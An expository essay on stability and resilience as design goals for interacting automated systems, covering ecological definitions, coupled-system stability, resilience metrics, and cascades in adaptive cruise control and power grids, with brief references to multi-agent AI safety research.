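# Stability and resilience as design goals for interacting autonomous systems

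## What it means to resist a disturbance and to recover from one

Stability and resilience are design goals for systems that must keep working when something goes wrong. A stable system stays close to its intended state when disturbed. A resilient system may move far from that state, but it keeps or recovers its essential function. The difference matters a good deal where many automated machines act on one another, such as trading programs in a market, converters on a power grid, driverless cars at a junction, or software agents that run on language models. There, one machine's fault becomes the next machine's input, often before anyone has looked at it.

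Suppose a trading program receives an order thousands of times larger than its desk normally sends. One design resists the disturbance by checking the size and refusing the order, so nothing reaches the market. Another accepts the order, begins to sell and crashes, but recovers within the hour after staff cancel what remains of the order, reload the last good records and restart the program.

Real controls often combine resistance and recovery. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million but, through an input error, created one worth US$444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm in 2024, found that the firm's controls blocked US$255 billion of the basket. The other US$189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day, which had sold US$1.4 billion of shares by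 the time the trader cancelled the order. Some European indices dropped for a few minutes over the same period. The firm had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, so limiting the sale depended on a partial block, a slow selling schedule and a person noticing the error.

The mistyped basket was a disturbance, which is any event inside or outside a system that pushes it away from its intended behaviour. The selling algorithm was an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Coupling is how strongly and quickly a change in one system changes another. Two trading programs that respond to the same price are coupled even if their owners don't know of each other, because a sale by one changes the price the other responds to.

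### Two meanings from ecology

Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of forests and fish. Limn's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* describes how Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a design science of resilience in *Brittle Power*, their 1982 book on energy and national security, and credited the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling with the idea.

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished resilience from stability because he thought his colleagues were using "stability" for too many things. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and still maintain the same relationships between the populations in the system, which allows the system to persist.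 A system without resilience risks losing some of its members for good.

His best example is an insect, the spruce budworm, in the forests of eastern Canada. Between outbreaks it is exceedingly rare, because predators and parasites hold it at a low level. Meanwhile balsam fir crowds out the spruce and birch that grow beside it. When a run of unusually dry years coincides with mature stands of fir, the budworm multiplies faster than its enemies can eat it and destroys much of the mature fir. That takes away its own food, and its numbers collapse. Spruce suffers less and birch not at all, so both regain ground, while young fir comes up thickly underneath and the cycle starts over. Holling counted six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. On his definitions the community is highly unstable, and it is resilient because it is unstable: without the outbreaks, fir would exclude the other trees.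 (This is his own reading of the field data of the time.)

A ball in a valley illustrates the distinction. The ball's position is the state of the system, and the valley floor is the equilibrium. If the ball is pushed a little, it rolls back, and the system is more stable in the 1973 sense the faster the ball returns and the less it overshoots. If the ball is pushed over the rim, it rolls into the next valley and stays there. Holling called the region from which the ball returns by itself the domain of attraction. He also drew a version in which the valley is a bowl with a slice cut out of one side, so that a ball swinging high enough leaves through the gap. How much disturbance such a system can take depends on the width of the safe region and the height of the gap's lowest point above the floor.

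The valley can also change shape while the ball sits at the bottom. Fishing boats on Lake Michigan caught around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years and collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct there. The probable trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread into the lakes through a canal and was still scarce at the time. Holling thought that decades of heavy fishing had already worn away the trout's resilience with no obvious sign of trouble, and that something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come. For a designer of machines, a long record of steady output likewise shows that the ball is near the bottom of its valley, but not how close the rim has come.

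Two decades later, in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) renamed the near-equilibrium property engineering resilience and measured it by resistance to disturbance and speed of return. He defined ecological resilience as the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it flips into another regime, where different variables and processes control its behaviour. He associated the first with engineers' desire for fail-safe design and the second with people who search for "safe-fail" designs, but defined neither phrase. The natural reading is that a fail-safe design is meant to prevent failure altogether, while a safe-fail design is built on the assumption that some failure will come and is meant to keep it survivable. Railway engineers, however, call a brake fail-safe when it clamps on after losing air pressure, which on this reading is closer to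 safe-fail.

The two properties can work against each other. During the 1950s and 1960s, spraying kept budworm numbers down, protected the pulp and paper industry and encouraged companies to build more mills. It also left large, uniform areas of half-eaten forest, which Holling judged vulnerable to a worse outbreak than any before. The crisis in New Brunswick came instead when a forest inventory in the late 1970s found that there would be too little timber to supply the mills.

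Holling looked for a counterexample to the idea that steadiness always reduces resilience and found one in warm-blooded animals, which flourish while tightly regulating their temperature within a few degrees of death. He compared the range of internal temperature that different animals survive: about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for birds and mammals. The regulated part did become more fragile, but the animal benefited because a steady body temperature lets it live in far more places. Five overlapping mechanisms, none very efficient alone, regulate that temperature. Holling concluded that less variability "inevitably" means less resilience in the part under control. Three groups of animals and some badly managed forests and fisheries are weak evidence for "inevitably", and they provide little direct evidence about machines. They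 are still a good reason to check where the variability has gone when something is tightly controlled.

### Which word means what

The distinction between resisting a disturbance and recovering from one does not match Holling's distinction between stability and resilience. In the 1973 paper, a system that moves and then returns quickly counts as stable, and the 1996 chapter groups resistance and quick return together under engineering resilience. Holling distinguishes between behaviour near the equilibrium and survival far from it, while designers usually distinguish between keeping a disturbance from moving the system and dealing with it once it has.

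| After a disturbance, the system... | 1973 term | 1996 term | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| barely moves | stability | engineering resilience | stability |
| moves, then returns quickly | stability | engineering resilience | resilience |
| swings widely but keeps its essential relationships or function | resilience | ecological resilience | resilience |

From here on, stability means staying close to the intended state under disturbance, and resilience means keeping or regaining the essential function after a disturbance has moved the system. This definition of resilience is wider than Holling's in that it includes systems that change regime but keep or regain their function. For example, a payment service that loses its main data centre and continues on a slower backup has changed regime, but it is resilient because payments still go through. How to measure either goal is a separate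 question. "Crisis stability" in military strategy is a different concept, meaning that neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first.

Other writers define these terms differently, sometimes within a single document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement by more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and government institutes, has a companion report on AI agents, which are programs that plan and act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. The companion report defines "multi-agent stability" as resilience against failures that arise from interaction. It defines "adversarial resilience" as the capacity to withstand, detect and recover from attack, which includes resistance as well as recovery. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) likewise uses one term for withstanding, adapting and recovering. A requirement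 that a system be "resilient" is therefore vague unless it specifies which behaviour it covers.

A system that resists disturbances well may recover from them poorly, or the reverse, so a test of one ability is poor evidence of the other. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined groups of programs that learn a shared task by trial and error. Some groups recovered well from a variety of bad starting positions but failed under persistent noise or outside forces, because small errors kept misleading their choice of action. Others performed reliably under continuous noise but could not recover from an unusual position, often because their training had rarely included one.

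### Stable parts, unstable whole

All of this concerns one system and its valley. With several machines there is a further difficulty, which a small model shows. Let *x* and *y* be the distances of two machines from their intended states. Alone, each corrects itself: d*x*/d*t* = −*x* and d*y*/d*t* = −*y*, so any error dies away. Now couple them, so that an error in either pushes the other in the same direction with strength *k*:

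d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *ky*

d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + *kx*

Adding the two lines gives d(*x* + *y*)/d*t* = (*k* − 1)(*x* + *y*). The joint error shrinks if *k* is below 1 and grows without limit if *k* is above 1, even though each machine's own correction is unchanged. The sign of the coupling matters as much as its size. If the second line is instead −*y* − *kx*, so that the machines' effects on each other have opposite signs, *x*² + *y*² shrinks at the same rate whatever the value of *k*.

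DC converters that are each stable alone can become unstable when connected. A DC converter adjusts voltage for a load and holds the power constant, so when its input voltage falls, it draws more current. The extra current causes a larger voltage drop along the supply line, which lowers the input voltage again. Cezar, Rajagopal and Zhang (2015) studied two converters in series, each stable by itself under linear feedback control. They proved in *Stability of Interconnected DC Converters* that for every choice of such controllers, there are line resistances at which the pair is unstable. If more converters are added with the controllers and line resistance fixed, the chain eventually reaches a length beyond which it cannot be stable.

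Cezar and colleagues proposed adding a capacitor across each converter's input, which requires no change to the converter's internals. The capacitor supplies the brief extra current locally, so a disturbance in one converter hardly reaches its neighbour. For two converters, they showed that a suitable capacitor secures stability at every line resistance. The more popular fix, a resistor at the output, would waste at least half the power. Their proofs rely on a linear approximation, and they checked them only in simulations. They warned that very large capacitors could cause unwanted ripples in a real circuit.

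The general result about size is older. Robert May, a theoretical ecologist, asked in 1972 what happens when many self-correcting parts interact at random. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, restates his condition as

*d* > σ√(*nC*)

where *d* is the strength with which each part corrects itself, *n* the number of parts, *C* the share of possible links that exist and σ the typical strength of a link. Take *d* = 1, σ = 0.2 and *C* = 0.2. The condition holds up to about 125 parts and fails beyond that, with every part as well behaved as before.

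May assumed random links, but the links in food webs and engineered networks are not random. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012), Allesina and Tang found that predator–prey links, where one side gains what the other loses, are stabilising, while mutualistic and competitive links are destabilising. As Thorne gives the formula, the right-hand side is multiplied by (1 + ρ), where ρ is negative for predator–prey pairs. At ρ = −0.5, the limit in the example rises from 125 parts to 500. Thorne's own analysis separates each pair's give-and-take from its net imbalance. The system is stable at any size as long as the combined imbalance stays below the self-correction of the weakest part. By analogy, two programs are a destabilising pair if each sells because the other's selling has lowered the price.

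All these conditions describe small departures from an equilibrium. Holling made this point about May's work at the time. He argued that it showed complex systems might fluctuate more, but that a system with many equilibria might do so and still be more likely to persist. In the terms defined above, a large network can lose stability without losing resilience.

Nobody has equations for agents that run on language models like those for the converters, but similar arguments exist. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal construction in which two agents are each safe on every input when alone but unsafe as a pair that can exchange messages. It doesn't establish how often this happens. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, goes further and argues that the outcome depends more on which agents receive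 messages from which than on the quality of the individual models. It reports groups whose outputs varied dramatically when the order of the agents changed, and groups in which an early judgement spread whether or not it was correct. Safety in these papers is a broader property than stability, so the parallel with converters is loose, but the practical advice is the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks organisations that deploy agents to test them together, even when each one has passed on its own.

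## Setting the goal: what to protect and how to measure it

Judging a joint test of several machines requires first deciding what the group is for, so the first step in design is to name the function to protect, the people it serves, the disturbances it must survive and the period over which to judge it. For a payment system, a usable goal is that shops in one country can complete at least 95% of card payments within ten seconds, in every hour of the year, even if one data centre burns down.

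Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, use a raft to show how much depends on these choices. The raft carries a weight on top, and people walk about on it. It tilts and rights itself as long as they don't go too far to one side or all move at once. A heavier weight shrinks the range of safe movement, until the raft flips whatever they do. This is a stability problem only for someone who minds the raft capsizing. The problem also depends on where the system ends. If the system is only the raft and the weight, the people are disturbances, but if it includes the people, they can organise themselves to lean against a wave, and the raft only has to stay upright until they have finished what they came to do. The Citigroup trader in 2022 was in both positions, having placed the mistaken order and then cancelled it.

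Protecting a system is not always the same as protecting each of its components. Ludwig and colleagues imagine a raft made of several loosely tied sections. A big wave may flip one section and leave the others afloat, which is good for the raft but bad for anyone on that section. Protecting a component can also harm the system. A driverless car that stops whenever its sensors disagree protects its passengers, but if fifty such cars stop at once on the roads around a hospital, ambulances can't get through.

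Central banks faced the same choice in the financial crisis of 2008. According to *Resilience* (Schweitzer, 2026), they accepted the failure of some smaller banks to gain time to slow the breakdown. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky generalized this kind of loss into a "rule of sacrifice" in *Searching for Safety*, his 1988 book on risk. In a review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) explains that the whole stays safe only if its parts take risks and some of them fail, because a system whose parts never meet danger cannot adapt to a new one. Short objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who bears them. People who suffer from other people's errors are unlikely to be much comforted by a vague gain to everyone. A goal for the whole system should therefore specify which parts may fail and what their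 users are owed when they do.

### Four measures

Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a system at time *t*, and *x*\* the intended state. The simplest measure is the peak deviation, the largest distance between the two after a disturbance:

*D* = max |*x*(*t*) − *x*\*|

This measures stability directly. It suits functions with a hard limit, such as a bank balance that must not fall below zero, but it does not show how long the deviation lasts.

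Return time measures the speed of recovery from small disturbances. Close to an equilibrium, the error usually changes by a constant proportion in each unit of time:

*x*(*t*) − *x*\* ≈ (*x*(0) − *x*\*) *e*^(λ*t*)

Here λ (lambda) is the error's rate of growth. If λ is negative, the error shrinks, and about 37% of it remains after a time 1/|λ|. A system with several variables has several such rates, and the one closest to zero sets the return time because that part of the error fades most slowly. (If the error oscillates as it fades, λ is a complex number and its real part gives the rate.) In the earlier model of two coupled machines, each machine alone has λ = −1 and a return time of 1. With a coupling strength of *k* = 0.9, their joint error has λ = −0.1 and a return time of 10. Testing the machines separately would therefore underestimate the pair's return time by a factor of ten.

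Designers need a different measure for large disturbances. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (2013), Menck, Heitzig and colleagues proposed basin stability, the share of randomly chosen starting states from which the system returns to the intended one. A designer estimates it by drawing *T* starting states at random, simulating each and counting the *M* that return. The estimate is *S* = *M*/*T*, with a standard error of √(*S*(1 − *S*)/*T*). With 500 starting states, the standard error is below 0.023, even for a system with hundreds of variables.

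They use a simple model of the Amazon rainforest to show why return time isn't enough. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, which brings more rain. In a dry area, a forest can therefore maintain itself only if it covers more than a critical share of the land. Above that share, the cover *C* changes at the rate *g*(1 − *C*)*C* − *mC*, where *g* is the growth rate and *m* the death rate. Below it there is no growth, and the rate is −*mC*. The forested state settles at *C* = 1 − *m*/*g*, and λ there is *m* − *g*.

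With *g* = 1 and *m* = 0.2, the forest settles at 80% cover and has a return time of 1.25. If the critical share is 20%, the forest recovers from 80% of all starting covers. If a drier climate raises the critical share to 70%, the forest recovers from only 30% of them, but the return time is still 1.25. The value of λ doesn't depend on the critical share, so measuring recovery from small disturbances would give no warning.

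Ludwig and colleagues treat longer return times after a disturbance as a possible symptom of lost resilience in some systems, though they caution that the connection isn't straightforward. Schweitzer reports that recovery slowed in an open-source software project before it broke down. Slow recovery is therefore a reason to worry, even though fast recovery from small disturbances is only weak evidence that a system would recover from large ones.

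The two measures can favour opposite designs. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 identical oscillators that had to stay in step, each with eight links on average. As they rewired more of the links at random, the networks scored better on the standard linear test, but their basin stability fell exponentially. They conjecture that power grids and brains have layouts between regular and random because both kinds of stability matter in these systems. The result is a reason to check both measures, but it doesn't establish how to wire a grid, because the oscillators followed a textbook set of chaotic equations that differ greatly from the behaviour of real generators.

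Basin stability also depends on the range of starting states considered. If disturbances never push the forest below half cover, the 80% and 30% figures become 100% and 60%, even though the forest itself has not changed. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) tested the method on basins whose shapes make estimation difficult. The estimates were still meaningful where the boundary was fractal, meaning intricate at every scale. The method reached its limits where the basin was riddled with holes, so that starting states leading elsewhere lay arbitrarily close to those that led back.

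Plain basin stability also does not measure how long the return takes or what happens on the way. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) proposed counting only the starting states from which the system also meets a set condition, such as returning within a given time or staying inside a permitted region. For a payment service, for example, a return that takes a month should count as a failure.

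Earthquake engineers use a measure that combines the depth of a disruption with its length. Let *Q*(*t*) be the percentage of normal function available at time *t*. If the disturbance strikes at *t*₀ and full function is back at *t*₁, the lost function is

*L* = ∫ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁

Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed the framework behind this measure in 2003 for communities at risk from earthquakes. Bruneau and Reinhorn restate its aims as fewer failures, smaller consequences and shorter recovery. They treat robustness and rapidity as the ends, and redundancy and resourcefulness as the means.

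If the payment service drops to 40% and climbs steadily back over ten hours, it loses ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percent-hours, equivalent to a complete outage of three hours. A drop to 90% that lasts 30 hours also comes to 300. Shops might cope with one failed payment in ten but not six in ten, so the total is more useful when reported with the peak deviation. If some of the function never returns, there is no *t*₁, and the loss keeps growing the longer it is measured.

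### What irreversible damage does to the comparison

Once each disruption is assigned a loss, a designer can compare a system that mostly resists disturbances with one that mostly recovers from them. Suppose 100 disturbances a year reach the system. Design A lets through only 0.1% of them but recovers poorly, so each one causes a loss of 1,000. Design B lets through 10% but recovers quickly, so each one causes a loss of 5. The expected annual loss is 100 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 100 for A and 100 × 0.1 × 5 = 50 for B. On these invented figures, B is better even though it lets through a hundred times as many disturbances.

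Now suppose that one in 1,000 of the disturbances that get through does irreversible damage, with a further loss of 100,000. This adds 100 to the expected loss from each disturbance that gets through. A's expected yearly loss rises to 0.1 × 1,100 = 110, and B's to 10 × 105 = 1,050. B's loss rises more because a hundred times as many disturbances get through, and its strength at recovery doesn't help with irreversible damage. A has the lower expected loss once about one in 20,000 of the disturbances that get through is irreversible.

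The problem would probably not appear within ten years. B lets through about 100 disturbances in that time, and there is about a 90% chance that none of them is irreversible. In that case, recorded losses would be about 500 for B, compared with an average of about 1,000 for A, and a manager who relied on those records would choose B.

All this takes A's blocking rate for granted. The table shows what happens if A is worse than its designer believes.

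| Share that A lets through | A's yearly loss, all damage reversible | A's yearly loss, some damage irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 110 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| *Design B, for comparison* | *50* | *1,050* |

When irreversible damage is counted, A is the better choice only if it lets through less than about 0.95%. A modest doubt about the 0.1% figure can therefore change the decision. Suppose the designer is 90% sure of that figure but thinks there is a 10% chance that A's checks share a flaw and let through 10%. A's expected loss is then 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 11,000, or about 1,200, which is more than B's.

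The sum also treats an irreversible loss as a large bill. That is reasonable for a firm that can pay 100,000 and carry on. If the loss would end the firm or kill someone, savings in other years don't make up for it, and the chance that it ever happens is a better measure. Over 50 years, that chance is about 39% with B and about 0.5% with A, assuming A lets through only 0.1%.

### Known dangers and unknown ones

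The example assumes that somebody can list the disturbances and estimate how often they occur. Wildavsky argued for resilience because this is often impossible. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist* about the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, contrasts anticipation, which prevents harm before it occurs, with resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. His sense of resilience is narrower than the one used here.

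Wildavsky argued that the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. A society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it would need to respond. The cost of this protection also drives out small producers and leaves a few large organisations, which are likely to respond to a surprise late and all in the same wrong way. Harm becomes rarer but more likely to be catastrophic. Wildavsky wanted to protect in advance only against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and to use variety to deal with the rest. For energy, that meant relying on no single source. If solar power failed because the climate changed or demand stayed unexpectedly high, nuclear power could fill the gap.

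The 1988 book gave a more definite rule. According to Short, Wildavsky thought anticipation was the better strategy only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he preferred more resilience and less anticipation, because prevention might do more harm than good and would sacrifice the benefits of whatever it stopped. By this rule, anticipation suits mistyped orders, since traders are known to make such errors and a size limit stops them. An unforeseen interaction between two firms' software agents calls for more resilience, because the firms can't predict it well and don't know in advance what to do about it.

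Wildavsky also relied on backups, but accepted that they work only if they fail independently of the parts they replace. Short thought this condition was critical because large, tightly coupled systems are prone to accidents in which failures combine. For example, two copies of the same program are poor backups for each other if the same input crashes both.

The most serious objection is that some harm is irreversible, and learning by trial and error requires a next trial. Short pointed to damage to the biosphere, which he thought might be nearing a threshold beyond which it could not recover. Wildavsky had already made an exception in his letter for the most dangerous evils, and according to the publisher's summary of the book, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But someone has to recognise those dangers in advance, and he thought people lacked that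 foresight.

However, consequences are often easier to foresee than causes. A company may be unable to list the faults that could lead a software agent to delete its customer records, but it knows that records without a backup can't be recovered. It can therefore restrict deletion whatever the cause, and give the agent more freedom where staff can reverse its mistakes. With this approach, the designer first sorts actions by whether their effects can be undone, then estimates how likely each fault is.

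Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, gives a historical example of people trying to prevent a threat they only partly understood. During the Black Death, the Venetians didn't know that a bacterium caused the plague, but they knew that something was spreading it, so they quarantined incoming ships. Baum concluded that reducing risk and building resilience are generally about equally suitable for poorly understood threats. He made exceptions for superintelligent AI and extraterrestrials, if either proved vastly more powerful than humanity, because little could make people resilient to such a threat and lowering its probability might work better. The argument rests on a few examples, two of them hypothetical, but it does show that ignorance of a threat isn't enough reason to choose recovery over prevention.

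The International Risk Governance Center treats conventional risk assessment and resilience as complements (IRGC, 2018). In its resource guide, risk assessment is the standard approach for simple systems with good data and well-understood threats, and resilience supplements it where systems are complex or threats are uncertain. Preparing every mile of a coast for the strongest hurricanes would be prohibitively expensive, so the guide advises identifying and protecting the functions whose loss would do the most damage.

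The guide also warns of moral hazard, since people who trust a system to recover may take more risks with it. Suppose B's users in the example above become careless because each disruption causes a loss of only 5, and the number of disturbances doubles. Their ordinary losses would rise from 50 to 100 a year, which they might hardly notice, but the full expected loss would rise from 1,050 to 2,100.

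### The cost of having both

Schweitzer argues that resilience is a compromise between robustness and adaptivity, rather than as much as possible of each. Robustness is the ability to withstand shocks, which is close to stability as defined here, and adaptivity is the ability to respond to change. A system with little of either can neither absorb a shock nor recover from a bad state. When a system has a lot of both, its managers are under pressure to use its capacity for change, and constant reorganisation reduces its robustness. The changes that help a system leave a bad state can also push it out of a good one. A trading program that retunes itself after every small loss carries a similar risk, since it may abandon settings that were working.

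Schweitzer's main evidence is a ten-year study of one open-source software project. As the project grew, one manager came to coordinate most of the work. Every measure of performance rose, but the project now depended heavily on that person. Losing the manager after internal conflicts nearly ended the project. It survived by spreading the work more evenly and settled at an acceptable level of performance, below its earlier peak. One project can't establish a general trade-off, and Schweitzer's diagram of the whole cycle is a sketch rather than a plot of data. Groups of volunteers may also differ from groups of machines, which don't have personal conflicts over leadership. The dependence on one central node applies more readily to machines, since many agents may rely on a single scheduler or data feed.

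The case also shows why the goal should include a measure of resilience alongside the usual measures of output. Managers told interviewers that reducing resilience was rational for them because their pay depended on performance. Schweitzer's example is the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, which cut safety margins and fallback structures to improve its figures before a planned stock-market flotation. Performance rose for a while, and then the system broke down. The trains still run, but Schweitzer cites estimates that restoring a good balance between performance and resilience may take more than a decade.

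## Tracing how interacting machines turn a small disturbance into a cascade

After choosing a function to protect, a designer needs to find how a small disturbance could grow large enough to threaten it. In a cascade, one component's failure or reaction triggers others, so the total effect exceeds the first disturbance. Inspecting the components separately may miss a possible cascade, as with the DC converters that became unstable together even though each was stable alone.

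The designer first lists what each machine reacts to, how strongly and how soon, and which data, software or equipment it shares with the others. The designer then draws each reaction as an arrow on a diagram, labelled with its strength and delay. Multiplying the strengths along a path shows how much a disturbance grows or shrinks by the end of it. A path is dangerous if the product exceeds 1, especially if the path leads back to its starting point, because the disturbance can then go round again and grow further.

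Suppose a bookseller's program resets the price of a book every morning to 10% above a rival's price, because the shop has better reviews. Every evening, the rival's program resets its price to 2% below the first shop's. Each rule makes sense alone, but if the first shop's price rises by £1, the rival's rises by 98p, and the next morning the first shop's rises by £1.08. The loop gain is how much further disturbance one unit of disturbance produces after one trip round a feedback loop. Here it is 1.078, and any value above 1 makes the disturbance grow. The prices double in just over nine days, which gives someone time to notice. If the programs ran the same loop every second, the prices would double in just over nine seconds.

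### Growth along a chain

A disturbance can also grow without any loop. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it when the gap to the car ahead becomes too short, so on a busy road a slowdown can pass down a line of cars that use it. If each car slows by 1.1 times as much as the one ahead, the slowdown grows to 2.6 times its original size after ten followers. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to 0.35 times its original size. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances don't grow as they pass from car to car. A single driver would hardly notice the problem, because at a factor of 1.1 a 6 mph slowdown becomes only 6.6 mph in the next car.

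The control software in commercial cars is proprietary, and *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) notes that researchers can only infer its logic from driving data. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues did this for seven 2018 car models in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019). They drove each car behind a leader that changed speed in set patterns, recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving, and fitted a simple equation to each car's response. All seven were string unstable at both the shortest and longest following distances the driver could select.

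They then tested one of these car models in a real line of eight cars, seven of them using cruise control at the shortest following distance. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car behind it braked harder than the one in front, until the last fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the system handed control back to the driver. The disturbance grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, or about 23% per car. The fitted equation, which was based on pairs of cars, underestimated this growth, predicting that the last car would slow only to just under 34 mph. The test covered only one car model at its least favourable setting. In simulations of the same car at the longest following distance, the disturbance still grew, but much more slowly.

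Later road tests have mostly found the same instability. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a 2025 review by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, reports that a 2021 test of ten cars in Hungary found string instability. Another group drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 km on public roads and found that lines of more than three or four became too unstable. However, one collection of experiments found that longer time gaps promoted string stability, so Gunter and colleagues' result at the longest setting may not hold for every car. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) still describes commercial systems as "not necessarily string stable".

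Automated following can be stable. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison in which the same four cars were string unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control and string stable when they exchanged data by radio. A single well-designed car can also help the traffic behind it. For *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues drove one specially programmed car through the morning rush on a motorway near Nashville in November 2022. The variance of speed over the 1.4 km behind the car was half that in front of it. The oscillations reappeared about 600 m behind the car, as one would expect if the other vehicles kept amplifying them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used one car on one morning.

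### Corrections that arrive too late

Delay is one reason a machine that corrects errors can make them worse. For example, a cloud service might have ten servers too many and a program that each minute removes as many servers as the latest reading shows to be surplus. If the reading is up to date, one correction is enough. If it is a minute old, the program removes ten servers twice, then adds ten back twice. The surplus runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and keeps repeating. If the reading is two minutes old, the swings grow: 10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30. With the one-minute delay, halving each correction would make the swings die away. A designer therefore has to consider the strength and the delay of a reaction together.

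Korbmacher and colleagues analyse a simple model of a car in which the same thing happens. Let *v* be the car's speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *T* the desired time gap in seconds, so that the desired speed is *s*/*T*. The car approaches that speed gradually:

d*v*/d*t* = (*s*/*T* − *v*)/τ

Here τ (tau), the relaxation time, measures how slowly the car responds. Suppose the speed of the car ahead oscillates, and let ω be 2π divided by the period of the oscillation. Solving the equation gives the factor by which the follower enlarges or reduces it:

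*G* = 1/√((1 − *T*τω²)² + *T*²ω²)

At every frequency, each car's oscillation is no larger than that of the car ahead if the time gap *T* is at least twice the relaxation time τ. This is the condition for string stability that Korbmacher and colleagues give. When both times are one second, very slow oscillations pass along almost unchanged and rapid ones die out, but an oscillation with a period of about nine seconds grows by 15% per car and is 4.2 times as large after ten cars. Doubling the time gap to two seconds removes the growth.

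Tests of five cars in Sweden found reaction times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. Reaction time isn't the same quantity as relaxation time, but a relaxation time of 1.7 seconds would require a time gap of 3.4 seconds in this model. The international standard for these systems gives a range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Korbmacher and colleagues blame manufacturers' preference for a smooth and comfortable ride, which leads to slow responses that are bad for the traffic behind.

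Real systems also react to the speed of the car ahead, and this makes string stability easier to achieve. The more general condition is

*b*² − *c*² ≥ 2*a*

where *a* is the acceleration per metre of extra gap, *b* the change in acceleration per unit of the car's own speed, and *c* the same for the speed of the car ahead. With the values that Gunter and colleagues fitted to the car in their eight-car test, the left side is about 0.03 and the right side about 0.10. This calculation leaves out the sensor delay entirely, so faster sensors alone would not have made that car string stable. It also needed a firmer response or a longer gap.

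### Failures that trigger failures

In a line of cars the disturbance changes size, while in a power grid what spreads is often a whole failure: a line either carries current or it doesn't. Suppose each failure causes *R* others on average. The first failure leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*², and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

That gives 2 failures at *R* = 0.5, 10 at *R* = 0.9 and 100 at *R* = 0.99. When *R* is close to 1, a small change in how machines affect one another therefore makes a large difference to the expected damage. When *R* is above 1, the sum has no limit and only the size of the system stops the growth. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) explains that outcomes then tend to fall into two groups, with many cascades still dying out early by luck and the rest becoming very large.

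*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) used 14 years of records from a large North American utility to estimate how many further outages each line outage leads to. The researchers treated outages separated by less than an hour as one cascade. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute marked a new generation. The 10,942 automatic line outages formed 6,687 cascades, and 84% of these stopped at the first generation. On average, each outage led to 0.28 others.

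The formula then gives about 1.4 outages for each initial one. The actual average was 1.6 per cascade, because some cascades began with several outages at once. But 0.7% of the cascades involved ten or more outages. Of the ten lines most involved in initial outages, only six were among the ten most involved in later ones. A utility that strengthened only the lines that most often start cascades would therefore neglect several of those that most often spread them.

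The figure also depended heavily on the weather. It was 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in those with it. Dobson and colleagues caution that storms cause many independent outages, and their method counts any outage within the hour as part of the cascade. Some of the 0.55 therefore probably comes from outages with a shared cause rather than from one line bringing down another. Even so, an average over all weather would be a poor estimate for storms.

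Tracing only one kind of failure can also give the wrong *R*. Suppose each failed power line causes, on average, 0.3 further line failures and 0.5 failures of control computers, while each failed computer causes 0.3 further computer failures and 0.5 line failures. Counting only the effects of lines on lines gives an expected total of 1.4 failed lines for each initial line failure. Counting both kinds, each failure causes 0.8 others, so the expected total is five failures, about three of them lines. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) found the same bias in cascading blackouts, where counting only one type of outage made the system look further from the critical point than it was.

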